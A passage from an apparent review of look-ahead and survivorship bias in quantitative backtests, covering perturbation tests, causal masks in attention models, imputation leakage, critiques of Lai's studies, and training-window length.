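Zhang and colleagues checked their explanation by altering future data, which also works as a general test. A researcher records the portfolio the pipeline chooses on some date, changes every price after that date, and runs the pipeline again. If the portfolio for that date changes, the pipeline has used future data. QuantCortex, Chan and Lee's auditing software, includes this test. It also stops the run if a feature was not yet available at the time of the decision, if a training example's outcome was still unknown when the model was fitted, or if a trade occurs in the same price bar as the decision.

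In the benchmark's same-day-open error, the portfolio trades on the morning of day *t* using features that draw on data up to that day's close. Changing prices after the close doesn't change the portfolio, so the pipeline passes the test. The test detects the error only if the cutoff is the moment of the trade, so Zhang and colleagues needed a separate check that masks the fields from later in the day.

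A second weakness is that the test examines only the dates and changes that someone tries. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, turns the idea into a formal property. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two data sets that agree on everything available by time $t$ and may differ on everything after it. A pipeline is free of look-ahead if

$$\text{decision}_t(I) = \text{decision}_t(I')$$

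for every time $t$ and every such pair. Running the test can show that a pipeline violates this, but no number of passes can show that it never will.

Fonseca instead inspects the pipeline without running it. Each piece of data is labeled with the period it describes and the date it became available. Earnings for the quarter to March, for example, might not be available until May. The checker tracks the availability dates through every calculation and rejects the pipeline if any decision uses data that was not yet available.

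No checker can detect look-ahead in every program. If a pipeline may calculate availability dates from the data, someone could write one that leaks only if some other program stops running. Checking that pipeline for leaks would mean solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. Fonseca therefore requires availability dates to come from a fixed schedule, which ordinary backtests can usually satisfy. With that restriction, the checker accepts only pipelines free of look-ahead, and its running time grows in proportion to the pipeline's length.

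Fonseca compared the methods on 33 leaking pipelines and 20 clean ones. The future-alteration test missed 18 of the leaks, in some cases because the leak affected only dates between the ones it sampled. A test that compares results across shifted windows of data missed all 33. The checker missed none, but it rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines. Some of these subtract a future value from itself, which is harmless, but the checker doesn't cancel the terms. Fonseca built the cases to defeat the tests, so 18 out of 33 isn't the failure rate to expect in ordinary code. The checker's guarantee also covers only pipelines written in Fonseca's notation, and most backtests are ordinary Python programs.

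Running a strategy through a second backtesting program is a weaker check. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five programs, and the results agreed exactly when trading costs were excluded. This suggests the arithmetic is right, but if the signal already contains future data, all five programs will produce the same inflated ratio.

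Language models can find many of these errors in ordinary code, but they also report many that aren't there. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, wrote 48 flawed backtests and paired each with a clean version that differed in one detail. When they asked a DeepSeek model to find problems in the code without naming any types of error, it caught 35 of the 48 flaws but also reported problems in 45 of the 48 clean versions. It found all six look-ahead errors but only one of six cases of full-sample preprocessing, although preprocessing did little harm in the two experiments that measured it.

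The prompt made a large difference. When it included a list of the possible errors and a warning that clean code is common, the same model found every flaw and flagged none of the clean versions. GPT-4o mini, given the same instructions, still flagged 38 of the 48 clean versions. All four models in the study are small and inexpensive, and the backtests are short artificial examples, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do on a real research codebase.

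These checks all need the code or a detailed description of it, and readers of a published result often have neither. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, audited 30 studies of trading systems built on language models and found that the studies generally describe the system's design more clearly than the assumptions behind its evaluation, such as when trades take place and what data were available at the time.

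## Can the choice of stocks and data carry hindsight?

The choice of stocks can inflate even the clean Sharpe ratios of Zhang and colleagues. Their panel covers 439 S&P 500 companies over fifteen years. All 439 were present on at least half of the trading days, and the number never fell below 422. Takeovers, bankruptcies and demotions change the index much faster than that, so the panel probably consists of companies that were still around near the end of the period. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not model which companies would have been on the list at each date.

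An investor in 2016 could not have drawn up such a list. Survivorship bias is the error of leaving companies out of a sample because they later failed or disappeared. It is a form of look-ahead leakage that enters before anyone trains a model.

Listed companies often disappear. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, counted about 26,900 US companies from 1926 to 2006 in CRSP, the standard academic database of US share prices. A quarter of them were gone after 3.3 years and three quarters after 14 years.

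### Today's index, applied to the past

Suppose a manager wants to test a strategy on the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2006. An easy way is to take the index's members at the end of 2006 and use their prices back to January 2001. Daniel and colleagues measured the effect of this choice without any strategy. They put equal amounts into the 500 members of December 2006 and held them from January 2001, then did the same with the members of January 2001. The first portfolio earned 6.4% a year and the second 2.3%. Their Sharpe ratios, calculated without deducting a risk-free rate, were 0.4 and 0.1.

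The gap arises because the index adds companies that have grown and drops those that have shrunk. The 2006 list therefore excludes a company that collapsed in 2002 but probably includes one that tripled in value.

They repeated the comparison with the 500 largest US companies in eight ten-year periods from 1927 to 2006, choosing the companies at the end of each period and then at its start. Choosing them at the end gave higher returns in every period, by up to 8 percentage points a year. The difference in average returns is significant at the 5% level in only three of the eight periods, but the test is weak here because it treats the two portfolios as unrelated samples, although the same market moves both.

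Daniel and colleagues also ran ten portfolios that traded the 2006 members at random, holding each stock for about nine days. These earned 9.1% a year on average, with a Sharpe ratio of about 2. The return is believable, but the ratio is implausibly high because it implies annual volatility of about 4.5%. The buy-and-hold portfolio of the same stocks had volatility of about 16%, and the random portfolios were 80% invested on average, so a ratio near 0.7 would fit better.

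A researcher who can't obtain the historical list can still use random portfolios as a benchmark, by running random strategies with similar turnover on the same biased data and crediting the tested strategy only with what it earns beyond them. This removes the bias that all strategies share, but not any extra benefit to a strategy that favours fallen stocks, which tend to recover in this sample.

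Part of the problem in 2008 was access to data. Daniel and colleagues found that Bloomberg, Reuters, Datastream and Yahoo Finance did not record changes in index membership properly, and that reconstructing the S&P 500 at any past date required both CRSP and Compustat, a database of company accounts.

### Stocks that had to survive

CRSP includes companies that no longer exist, but a filter applied afterwards can bring survivorship bias back. An example is *Is attention truly all we need?* (Lai 2025, revised June 2026), a study of attention models for stock returns. Lai wrote it partly to prevent leakage, and criticises earlier papers for letting their models use data from later months.

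Lai's data are monthly returns on 420 large US companies. The test period starts in January 2013 and, in its longest version, ends in December 2022. The companies come from the top 15% by market value, and each had to be missing less than half of its data in the training period and none in the test period. Nobody could have applied the last condition in January 2013, because it depends on which companies would still be trading years later.

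Lai justifies the filter by the accounting idea of a "going concern", a business expected to keep operating, and argues that the selection is more realistic for practitioners because it protects investors from unexpected delistings such as that of Lehman Brothers. But an investor in 2007 couldn't have known whether Lehman Brothers would still have a share price in 2009, so the filter removes losses from the backtest that it couldn't have prevented in real trading.

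The bias should inflate the measured return of a portfolio that buys these stocks. To estimate roughly how much, suppose each stock's own return, apart from the market's, has a volatility of 30% a year and is pure chance. Over ten years, the standard deviation of the cumulative (log) return is 30% × √10, or about 95%. If the worst tenth of the stocks drop out of the sample, the average return of the rest is higher by 0.195 standard deviations, which is 18.5% over the decade or nearly 1.9 points a year. With portfolio volatility of 16%, that adds about 0.12 to the Sharpe ratio without any forecasting.

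The filter also affects what a model can learn. Every company in the training data survived to the end of the test, so no fall in price ended in bankruptcy, and buying after a crash looks safer than it was. This matters for the period that includes the pandemic, where Lai reports the proposed models' strongest results, Sortino ratios of 2.0 and 1.80. The Sortino ratio is like the Sharpe ratio but counts only downside variation as risk, and a sample without failures is missing some of the worst losses.

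Some effects of the stock selection lower returns. Many large companies disappear because another company buys them, usually at a premium, so leaving them out lowers the average return. A portfolio that sells stocks short also loses its best trades when failed companies are missing. The training-period condition favours companies listed by about the mid-1980s, which probably excludes many fast-growing technology firms, although an investor could have applied that rule at the time. The 420 companies cover only 21% of the two exchanges' market value, while the top 15% from which Lai chose them cover 85%.

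Lai does not report results without the filter, so the size of the bias is unknown. If Lai ranked companies by size at the start of the test, the bias is probably smaller than the 0.3 in the S&P 500 example, where hindsight also brought in companies that had risen into the index. The data description gives no date for the ranking. All of Lai's models use the same 420 stocks, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single ratio.

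### The last return of a failed company

Even a dataset that covers every company can leave out part of their losses. When an exchange removes a stock, its price series stops, often before shareholders learn what they will get back. The delisting return is the return from the last quoted price to the amount they get back. A backtest that omits it in effect assumes the investor sold at the last quoted price.

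If 2% of the stocks in an equally weighted portfolio fail each year, and each loses half of its remaining value after the last quote, leaving out the delisting returns overstates performance by one percentage point a year. Leaving them out understates the profit on a short position. The error is likely to matter most for small, weak companies, which equal weighting emphasises. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the treatment of delistings, so their benchmark does not measure this error.

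### When were the accounts public?

A company whose financial year ends in December may publish its accounts in March, but many databases record the figures under December. A backtest that matches accounts to prices by that date will trade on the year's profit at the start of January, two months or more before anyone outside the company could have seen it. Since share prices react when profits are published, the backtest buys shares shortly before good results are announced.

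The usual remedy is a fixed delay. Gu and colleagues, for example, use four months for quarterly figures and six months for annual ones. This is crude because a report published in February goes unused until June, which makes the backtest somewhat pessimistic, and the delay can still be too short for a company that files very late.

Delaying the use of accounting figures keeps a backtest from using them before they were published, but it doesn't keep out later restatements. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million for 2000 and corrects it to $20 million in 2002. If the database overwrites the old number, a backtest that buys stocks in 2001 uses the $20 million figure and excludes the company. TraderMath's *Look-Ahead and Survivorship Bias*, a course page, lists both errors among the common ways future information enters a backtest. A point-in-time database prevents them by storing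 every version of a figure with the date it became available. Fonseca's leak checker needs the same dates.

The studies covered here do not measure how much omitting the reporting delay or using restated accounts adds to a Sharpe ratio. The closest evidence is a robustness check in *Missing Financial Data* (Bryzgalova, Lerner and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2025). The paper delays all characteristics by six months and reports qualitatively the same results with a three-month delay or with longer ones. This suggests that the exact delay matters little once the accounts are public, but the check does not test using them on the last day of the financial year.

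### Filling the gaps

A machine-learning model needs a value for every predictor, and most companies lack some. Chen and McCoy (2022), in *Missing Values and the Dimensionality of Expected Returns*, show that the sample shrinks quickly as more predictors are required. In June 1985, 77.5% of stocks had values for all of the 25 best-covered predictors. Requiring 75 predictors would have left about 15% of stocks, and requiring 125 would have left almost none.

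Dropping incomplete stocks does not leak future information if the researcher checks completeness at the time of the trade, but it changes the sample. Bryzgalova and colleagues studied 45 characteristics of US companies from 1967 to 2020 and found that more than 70% of companies, which made up about half of total market value, lacked at least one. Stocks with extreme characteristics were missing data about twice as often as those in the middle (29% versus 14%), and long-short portfolios trade those extremes. For most characteristics, keeping only complete companies lowered the Sharpe ratios of the top and bottom tenths of stocks. Lai's filter differs because it requires future data to be complete.

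The alternative is imputation, filling each gap with an estimate, which leaks if the estimate uses later data. For example, the ratio of book value to market value falls when the share price rises. Suppose a company has a ratio of 1.0 at the end of 2003, no value for 2004, and 0.5 at the end of 2005 because its price doubled that year. A straight line between the known values gives 0.75 for 2004. An otherwise identical company whose price halved in 2005 would get 1.5. A model that trades at the end of 2004 can then pick next year's winners by buying stocks with low imputed ratios.

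Bryzgalova and colleagues tested how much accuracy the future adds. They hid known values, estimated them in several ways and measured the typical error, after converting each characteristic to a rank between −0.5 and 0.5:

| Method | Uses later values? | Error, scattered gaps | Error, year-long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and future values plus other characteristics | Yes | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Past values plus other characteristics | No | 0.16 | 0.19 |
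| Last known value | No | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Median of all stocks | No | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The median's error of 0.29 is the error from always guessing the middle rank. Using the company's past and its other characteristics removes much of that error, and adding future data removes only 0.01 or 0.02 more. That small improvement could still matter a great deal to a backtest if it comes from later price movements. Bryzgalova and colleagues avoid the risk by using only the backward-looking method in their portfolio tests, so they do not measure how much future data would inflate the results.

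Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff*, argue that some leakage can be worth accepting when filling in missing returns. Suppose a stock has 100 training days, half of them missing, followed by 100 complete test days. Filling the gaps with the average of the 50 known training returns leaks nothing but gives a noisy estimate of the training average. Filling them with the average of all 150 known returns halves the variance of that estimate, but a third of the estimate then comes from test-period returns, so a portfolio that favours stocks with high training averages will do well in the test by construction.

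Blanchet and colleagues estimate average returns several times, with data ending at different dates between the end of training and the end of the test. They then combine the estimates, choosing weights that minimise variance while keeping the result within a set distance of the training-only estimate. To measure look-ahead bias, they compare the portfolio's return in the test period with its return in a later period that the imputation never used. Their score is the variance plus the square of any average shortfall in the later period.

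In simulations, a blend with some future data scored best for all four patterns of missing data tested. The same was true in most tests on ten large US stocks from 2015 and 2016. But on these stocks, more future data usually reduced the variance only slightly, while the bias grew.

This score measures the quality of an estimate, not what an investor could have earned, and no investor could have used any of the test data. A researcher who accepts the trade-off therefore has to calculate the Sharpe ratio on the later, untouched period.

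Filling in missing values without future data may also barely reduce performance. Chen and McCoy compared simple averages across stocks with a more elaborate statistical method, using only data from the same month for both. When the forecasts used more than 40 combinations of the 125 predictors, the two methods gave similar returns and Sharpe ratios. Most of the predictors are nearly uncorrelated, so the known ones are little help in estimating the missing ones. Kelly and colleagues similarly replaced missing characteristics with zero. Lai criticises this as poor data quality and instead uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the predictors and reconstructs them. Filling with zeros is crude but uses no future information, while the autoencoder avoids it only if the researcher fits it on the training years alone.

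## When does an attention model need a causal mask?

Even point-in-time data can leak if a model reads a whole sequence of months at once, because its forecast for an early month can draw on data from later ones. Attention, the main component of a transformer, allows this by default, and a causal mask prevents it. Many attention models don't need a mask, though, because they read no data from after the trade. Whether a model needs one depends on how the researcher arranges its inputs and outputs.

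### How attention and the mask work

An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. In a model of stock returns, the items might be months. From each month's data the layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers), called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of month *t* with the key of month *j* to get a score,

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

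where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for month *t* is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\sum_i \exp(s_{t,i})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

Training adjusts how the layer computes the queries, keys and values, and so determines which months get the most weight.

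The attention calculation doesn't depend on the order of the months. Lai (2025), in *Asset Pricing in Pre-trained Transformers*, points out that a plain attention layer can't distinguish "I love cats" from "cats love me". Transformers therefore add a positional encoding, which is a set of numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence. The encoding gives the layer the order of the months but doesn't prevent it from using later ones. Attention comes from machine translation, where looking ahead is harmless because the whole sentence is available before the translation starts.

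A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax whenever month *j* is later than month *t*. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later months get no weight.

Take a sequence of four months and the output for month 2, with scores of 1, 0, 2 and 1:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential of the score | 2.72 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
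| Weight without a mask | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Weight with a causal mask | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with a centred three-month window | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0 |

Without the mask, 73% of the weight falls on months 3 and 4, which are still in the future at the end of month 2. With the mask, months 1 and 2 share all the weight. (That 0.73 turns up in both cases is an accident of these scores.)

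The mask must be applied before the softmax. Suppose a programmer computes the unmasked weights and then deletes those for months 3 and 4. The remaining weights, 0.20 and 0.07, still depend on the future because the softmax denominator included the scores of months 3 and 4. If month 3 had scored 0 instead of 2, the weight on month 1 would have been 0.37 instead of 0.20. The size of the output would therefore still depend on month 3's score.

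Some models limit attention to a sliding window of recent months, which saves computation. With a three-month window and the same four scores, the output for month 4 would put weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 on months 2, 3 and 4. Such a window avoids leakage only if it ends at the current month. The centred window in the last row of the table puts two thirds of the weight on the following month, which is the same mistake as the centred seven-day average.

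### Which layouts leak?

| Layout | What the layer compares | Output | Causal mask needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks at one date | Stocks with other stocks | One value per stock for that date | No |
| Window ending at the decision date | Months with other months | One forecast, for the next month | No |
| One output per month | Months with other months | A forecast after every month in the sequence | Yes |
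| Bidirectional recurrent network, one output per month | Each month with earlier and later ones | A forecast after every month in the sequence | Yes, but it isn't enough |

The transformer of Kelly and colleagues, which achieves a Sharpe ratio of 4.57, uses the first layout. Its attention layer compares companies with one another, using characteristics from a single date. If the data are point-in-time, an investor at that date could have seen all of them. A causal mask would make no sense here because the companies have no natural order. It would let the fifth company on the list draw on the third but not the other way round.

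In the second layout, the model might read a stock's characteristics from January to December 2015 and forecast its return in January 2016. Attention may use September's data when processing March's. But the investor trades at the end of December, when both months are in the past, so a mask would only limit how the model combines information the investor already has.

Only the third layout leaks. The model reads the same twelve months but makes twelve forecasts, one after each month. Without a mask, the forecast made at the end of January can draw on February's data. Most sets of characteristics include the latest monthly return, so February's data usually contain the return that the model is supposed to forecast.

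This leak can be large even before training. Suppose that monthly returns are pure noise, that the inputs are the returns themselves, and that the layer weights all twelve months equally. Every output except the last then contains the return to be forecast, as the centred seven-day average did, and its correlation with that return is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. This gives an R-squared of 8.3%, compared with about 0.4% for the best networks of Gu and colleagues on real returns. Training would make the leak much worse, because the model can reduce its errors almost to zero by moving all the weight to the next month.

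Recurrent networks read a sequence one month at a time and keep a hidden state, a summary that they update with each new month. An ordinary recurrent network doesn't need a mask, because in a sequence from January to December its state for March contains only data from January to March. A bidirectional network adds a second summary that runs backwards from the end of the sequence, so its state for March also contains data from April to December. This is harmless if the model makes a single forecast at the end of December, but it leaks future data if the model makes a forecast after each month. Masking an attention layer on top doesn't fix the leak, because March's state already includes December's data.

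Any other step that mixes months can leak future data in the same way. A convolution, which combines neighbouring months with fixed weights, leaks if it includes later months as well as earlier ones. Rescaling each month by the average of the whole sequence also leaks. One unmasked layer contaminates all the layers above it.

Leaving out the mask is an easy mistake. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, applies no causal mask in its standard transformer module unless the programmer supplies one. The complete transformer uses attention in three places, each with its own mask. In one of them, which compares the forecasts with past returns, the programmer must also shift the returns by one month. A causal mask allows month *t* to draw on itself, so if position *t* holds the return of month *t*, the model can copy the answer.

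### A missing mask can lower the measured performance

Whether a missing mask inflates the Sharpe ratio depends on which outputs the researcher tests.

Suppose a researcher trains an unmasked model on twelve-month windows, with a forecast of the next month after each month. For the first eleven forecasts, the input contains the answer, and the model learns to copy it. Only the twelfth is a real forecast, because the month it predicts is outside the window.

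If the researcher then runs the model over the test years and scores all the forecasts, most of them are copies and the results are extremely good. But if the researcher moves the window forward one month at a time and keeps only the last forecast, as a trader would, no future data enter the test. The model then has nothing to copy, so the copying it learned from eleven twelfths of its training is useless.

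A flexible model could learn to treat the last position differently, since the positional encoding identifies it. Even then, it would learn to predict returns from only one forecast in twelve, while a masked model learns from all twelve. Returns are so noisy that losing most of the training signal will probably make the unmasked model perform worse than the masked one. Its Sharpe ratio will be low, but not inflated by look-ahead leakage.

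The validation years can make the problem worse if the researcher chooses the settings with the smallest average error over all twelve forecasts, because this favours whichever model copies best.

A missing mask can make the R-squared absurdly high, or it can make the model look mediocre. In the second case, the researcher may conclude that attention doesn't suit financial data.

### Lai's charge against other papers

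Lai argues that attention models in asset pricing commonly suffer from future-data leakage because their designers left out the causal mask. Lai's examples include work by Kelly and colleagues, a 2023 study of Chinese stocks by Ma, Wang and Chen, and a 2024 model by Zhou and Wang. They also include *Deep Sequence Modeling* (Cong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) and *Asset Pricing and Deep Learning* (Zhang, 2022). According to Lai, rolling and expanding training windows reduce the leakage in these studies but don't eliminate it.

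A few paragraphs later, Lai concedes that some papers appear to avoid the problem because they apply attention across stocks or characteristics instead of across time. Lai's example is Kelly and colleagues, the most prominent name on the list of offenders. The concession is right, so they don't belong on that list.

The remaining four studies do apply attention or similar mechanisms across time, but that alone doesn't mean they need a causal mask. Lai argues that attention risks using future data because it computes its weights over the entire sequence. This is true only if the sequence extends beyond the forecast date, which it doesn't when the window ends on that date. Lai does not say, for any of the four, whether the model makes one forecast per window or one per month.

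Cong and colleagues compared several types of sequence model on US stocks. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory, had the best out-of-sample R-squared, and an LSTM with attention had the best portfolios once they excluded the smallest companies. Lai reports that the study used 54 characteristics of more than 20,000 stocks from 1970 to 2016, and that the R-squared was 0.45% for the LSTM, 0.13% for the plain recurrent network and 0.12% for the transformer.

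These figures are strong evidence that the tested forecasts contained no future returns, since even the untrained layer in the noise example had an R-squared of 8.3%. The bidirectional LSTM in the comparison would also have scored far higher than 0.45% if it had read later months. But the figures don't show that the transformer had a mask during training. It could have come last because it had learned to copy and then had nothing to copy, or because it was a large model trained on very noisy data. Lai prefers an explanation of the second kind, that a simplified transformer cannot handle so many stocks at once.

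*Asset Pricing and Deep Learning* made a similar comparison, using the predictors of Gu and colleagues and training spans of 5 to 40 years. According to Lai, a recurrent network with attention did slightly better than the transformer, and both had a higher R-squared than the other models. Lai gives no figures, so the size of the R-squared cannot serve as a check here.

Ma, Wang and Chen trained their model on 2,466 Chinese stocks, with 72 characteristics and 8 macroeconomic series from 2000 to 2019. It combines a convolution with a transformer, so masking only the attention layers might not be enough if the model makes one forecast per month. Lai's two papers differ on whether the best version of this model has three or four blocks of layers, which is a reason not to rely on their descriptions for finer points of design.

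Zhou and Wang use attention to compress many predictors into a few factors, and their best version combines an LSTM with six factors. If the factor values for a given month use data from later months, the returns the model calculates from them are contaminated too.

The charge against these four studies is therefore unproven. Anyone with the code could settle it quickly by checking the shape of the model's output and the last date in each input window. Lai makes the same objection to Quantformer, a transformer for Chinese stocks whose designers removed the masks from the attention layer. Depending on the layout, removing them could be an error or a sensible simplification.

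### How well do Lai's masked models test the mask?

Lai built two sets of models with causal masks. Both use the sample of 420 surviving US companies, and the predictors are 182 factors.

In the attention study, a small network first compresses the 182 series into 128. A recurrent network with layers of 64 and 32 units reads the result, and an attention layer combines its hidden states. Lai compares six kinds of attention, including one with a sliding window, against three recurrent networks without attention: a plain one, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler version of the LSTM).

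In the transformer study, Lai drops the recurrent network. The main model, SERT, is a transformer with a causal mask and a preliminary network that expands the 182 series to 420. Lai trains it on 102 months at a time.

Neither study runs the same model with and without the mask, so neither measures how much the mask matters. The closest comparison is between SERT and the standard transformers in the same paper, which lack SERT's preliminary network. For 2013 to 2021, SERT's R-squared reaches 11.9%, and the best standard model of the same type has 3.8%. But Lai doesn't state whether the standard models have masks. Even if they don't, the preliminary network could account for the whole difference. Before the pandemic, the gap was small, 8.5% against 7.8%.

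In the attention study, the best model by far is the plain recurrent network, which has no attention layer and so nothing to mask. Its R-squared is 11.4% for the period before the pandemic and 14.3% for 2013 to 2022, while no attention model exceeds 2.8%.

All these R-squared values are very high for monthly returns. The benchmark may be part of the reason, since Lai compares each forecast with the stock's own historical average, but that choice added only about three percentage points in the work of Gu and colleagues. A calculation error is also unlikely to be the explanation. In the June 2026 versions of both papers, Lai corrected a mistake that had understated the R-squared, and the average squared errors agree with the new values. Before the pandemic, the plain network's average squared error was 0.0053, about 12% below the 0.0060 of most of the other models.

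A real forecast of this quality would be extremely valuable. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, a monthly R-squared of 14.3% would raise the annual Sharpe ratio of a single stock from 0.4 to about 1.5, before any benefit from spreading the bets over 420 stocks. Lai's portfolios earned nothing like that. These are the results for 2013 to 2022 with equal weights and a cost of 0.20% of the value traded:

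| Model | Study | R-squared | Annual Sharpe ratio | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | Attention | 14.3% | 0.64 | 52% |
| SERT, four attention heads | Transformer | 11.5% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Full transformer with preliminary network, six heads | Transformer | 9.3% | 0.65 | 64% |
| Sliding-window attention | Attention | 1.9% | 0.79 | 9% |
| Global attention | Attention | 1.6% | 0.82 | 12% |
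| LSTM | Attention | 0.4% | 0.73 | 4% |
| Buy and hold | Both | – | 0.70 | 1% |

An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. The models with the highest R-squared have the lowest Sharpe ratios, and all three do worse than holding the stocks. Costs explain some, but not most, of this. Under Lai's other cost assumption, which doesn't depend on turnover, the plain network's Sharpe ratio was 0.73, still just below the 0.74 from buying and holding.

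### Forecasting returns or explaining them?

A more likely explanation for the high R-squared is that the models use data from the month they are supposed to forecast. The causal mask cannot prevent this, because it lets each month attend to itself.

Lai's formulas are inconsistent about timing. The opening statement of the model relates next month's return to this month's factors, as a forecast should. But the forecasting formula calculates the return of month *t*+1 from the attention output for month *t*+1, which contains the inputs at that position, and an appendix relates returns to factors from the same month. This indexing would be correct if Lai had lagged the factors by one month before feeding them to the network, so that position *t*+1 held the factors of month *t*. Lai doesn't mention such a lag.

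If there was no shift, the high R-squared is easy to understand, because the inputs are portfolio returns and large stocks tend to rise and fall with portfolios of other stocks. Using March's factor returns to explain a stock's return in March is a traditional exercise in asset pricing, and Lai lists it among the aims of the study. It measures how well the factors explain returns. It doesn't test forecasting, because an investor at the end of February doesn't know March's factor returns, so the 14.3% would not be comparable with the 0.45% of Cong and colleagues.

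Same-month data would also help explain the odd ranking of the models. The plain recurrent network passes the current month's hidden state directly to the output. The attention models average it with the states of many earlier months, which dilutes it. SERT has a bypass that adds each month's own input back to the attention output, and its R-squared is high again. This doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the LSTM and the GRU also pass on the current state directly, yet neither reaches an R-squared of 2%.

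The trading rule explains why the model's high R-squared produced no profit. Lai's portfolio buys a stock after a month in which both the model's figure and the actual return were positive, and sells after a month in which both were negative. The profit depends on the following month's return, but the rule never uses a forecast of that month. Even if the model forecast every return perfectly, its figure would always agree with the actual return, so the rule would only buy after each rise and sell after each fall.

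Same-month data would not inflate these Sharpe ratios. At the end of March, an investor knows March's factor returns and stock return, which are all the rule needs to choose the position for April. The ratios still reflect hindsight in the choice of stocks.

The portfolio results therefore don't show whether the masked attention models forecast well. Their higher Sharpe ratio, 0.82 against 0.70 for buying and holding, comes from a rule that rarely trades. Lai tests the differences in forecast errors for statistical significance, but not the differences in Sharpe ratios. With ten years of data, the standard error of each ratio is roughly 0.3. The standard error of the difference is smaller because the portfolios hold mostly the same stocks, but a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

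There are also small doubts about the masks. Lai builds the sliding-window model from a ready-made layer for long texts, whose window normally extends to both sides of each word. The window in Lai's formulas extends only backwards, but Lai doesn't explain how the layer was adapted. In the transformer paper, the mask formula hides the past and reveals the future if rows are outputs and columns are inputs. The matrix printed below it has the right orientation, so this is probably a notation error. The only code in either paper calculates the R-squared, so readers cannot check which masks the models used.

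Two experiments would answer most of these questions. The first trains the same model with and without the mask, then scores each version once on all its outputs and once on only the last output of each window. If the argument about copying is right, the unmasked model should score unrealistically well on all outputs but worse than the masked model on the last outputs. The second is the perturbation test, with the cutoff at the moment of the trade. If changing one month's factor returns changes the forecast for that same month, the model's input includes data from the month it is meant to predict, with or without a mask.

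## What do rolling and expanding windows prevent?

A rolling or expanding window prevents only one kind of look-ahead leakage. It limits which months a model can learn from, while a causal mask limits which months the model can use as input when it makes a forecast. Using such a window therefore doesn't prove that a backtest is free of look-ahead leakage, though researchers often treat it as proof.

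### The walk-forward test, step by step

Each round of a walk-forward test has four steps:

1. Fit the model on the training sample, once for each candidate setting, such as each strength of penalty.
2. Forecast the validation period with every fitted version and keep the setting with the smallest errors.
3. Forecast the next period with that version and record what the resulting portfolio earns.
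4. Move the dates forward and start again.

The recorded returns, joined end to end, form the out-of-sample series from which the researcher calculates the Sharpe ratio.

Gu and colleagues first train on 1957 to 1974, validate on 1975 to 1986 and forecast 1987. They then train on 1957 to 1975, validate on 1976 to 1987 and forecast 1988. The training sample is an expanding window that keeps its start date and gains a year each time, while the validation sample always covers the twelve years before the forecast year. They refit once a year because neural networks take a lot of computation to train and most of the stock characteristics they use change only once a year.

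A drawback of this design is that its forecasts rely on old data, because it estimates the parameters from the training sample alone and uses the validation years only to choose the settings. In the last round the training sample ends in 2003, so the forecasts for 2016 use relationships estimated from data at least twelve years old.

A rolling window has a fixed length and drops its oldest data as it moves. Three designs from the studies in the previous sections show how much "rolling" can cover:

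| Study | Training sample | Validation | Refit | Test begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Expanding, 18 to 47 years | Latest 12 years | Yearly | 1987 |
| Kelly and colleagues | Rolling, 5 years | None set aside | Monthly | February 1968 |
| Lai, attention models | Rolling, 553 months (46 years) | 119 months | Yearly | January 2013 |
| Lai, transformers | Rolling, 102 months (8.5 years) | 30 months | Yearly | January 2013 |

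Kelly and colleagues retrain every model for each of the 659 test months. They also train the transformer ten times from different random starting points and average the results, because the result of a single run depends on where it starts.

The length of a training window matters more than whether it is called rolling or expanding. Lai's attention study and Lai's transformer study both use rolling windows to forecast 2020, the year the pandemic hit. The attention model trains on data going back to 1964, which include several crashes, while the transformer model trains on data from January 2009 to June 2017, which include only the end of the 2008 financial crisis.

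### How far back should the training data go?

A long window averages out more noise but includes years in which the market worked differently. This trade-off is easy to calculate for the simplest forecast, a factor's average return.

Suppose the factor's monthly return has a standard deviation σ of 3%. Its true average isn't constant and drifts by a random step each month, with a standard deviation *d* of 0.03%. If a researcher estimates today's average from the last $T$ months, the squared error of the estimate is roughly

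$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T} + \frac{d^2\,T}{3}.$$

As the window grows, the first term (noise) shrinks and the second (staleness) increases. Their sum is smallest at $T = \sqrt{3}\,\sigma/d$, which is 173 months here.

| Window | Typical error of the estimated monthly average |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.87% |
| 60 months | 0.41% |
| 173 months | 0.32% |
| 720 months | 0.48% |

If the average drifts about three times as fast, by 0.1% a month, the best window is only 52 months. Nobody knows the true speed of drift, and it may differ between predictors, so theory alone can't determine the best length.

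Flexible models complicate the choice of window because they have more to estimate. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* that a complex model can fit the true relationship better but needs a longer window, which brings in more market change. They use a tournament to choose the type of model and the window together, with candidate windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and the entire history. By this reasoning, comparing a linear model and a random forest on the same 64 months may handicap the forest, and comparing them on the full history may handicap whichever model adapts better to change.

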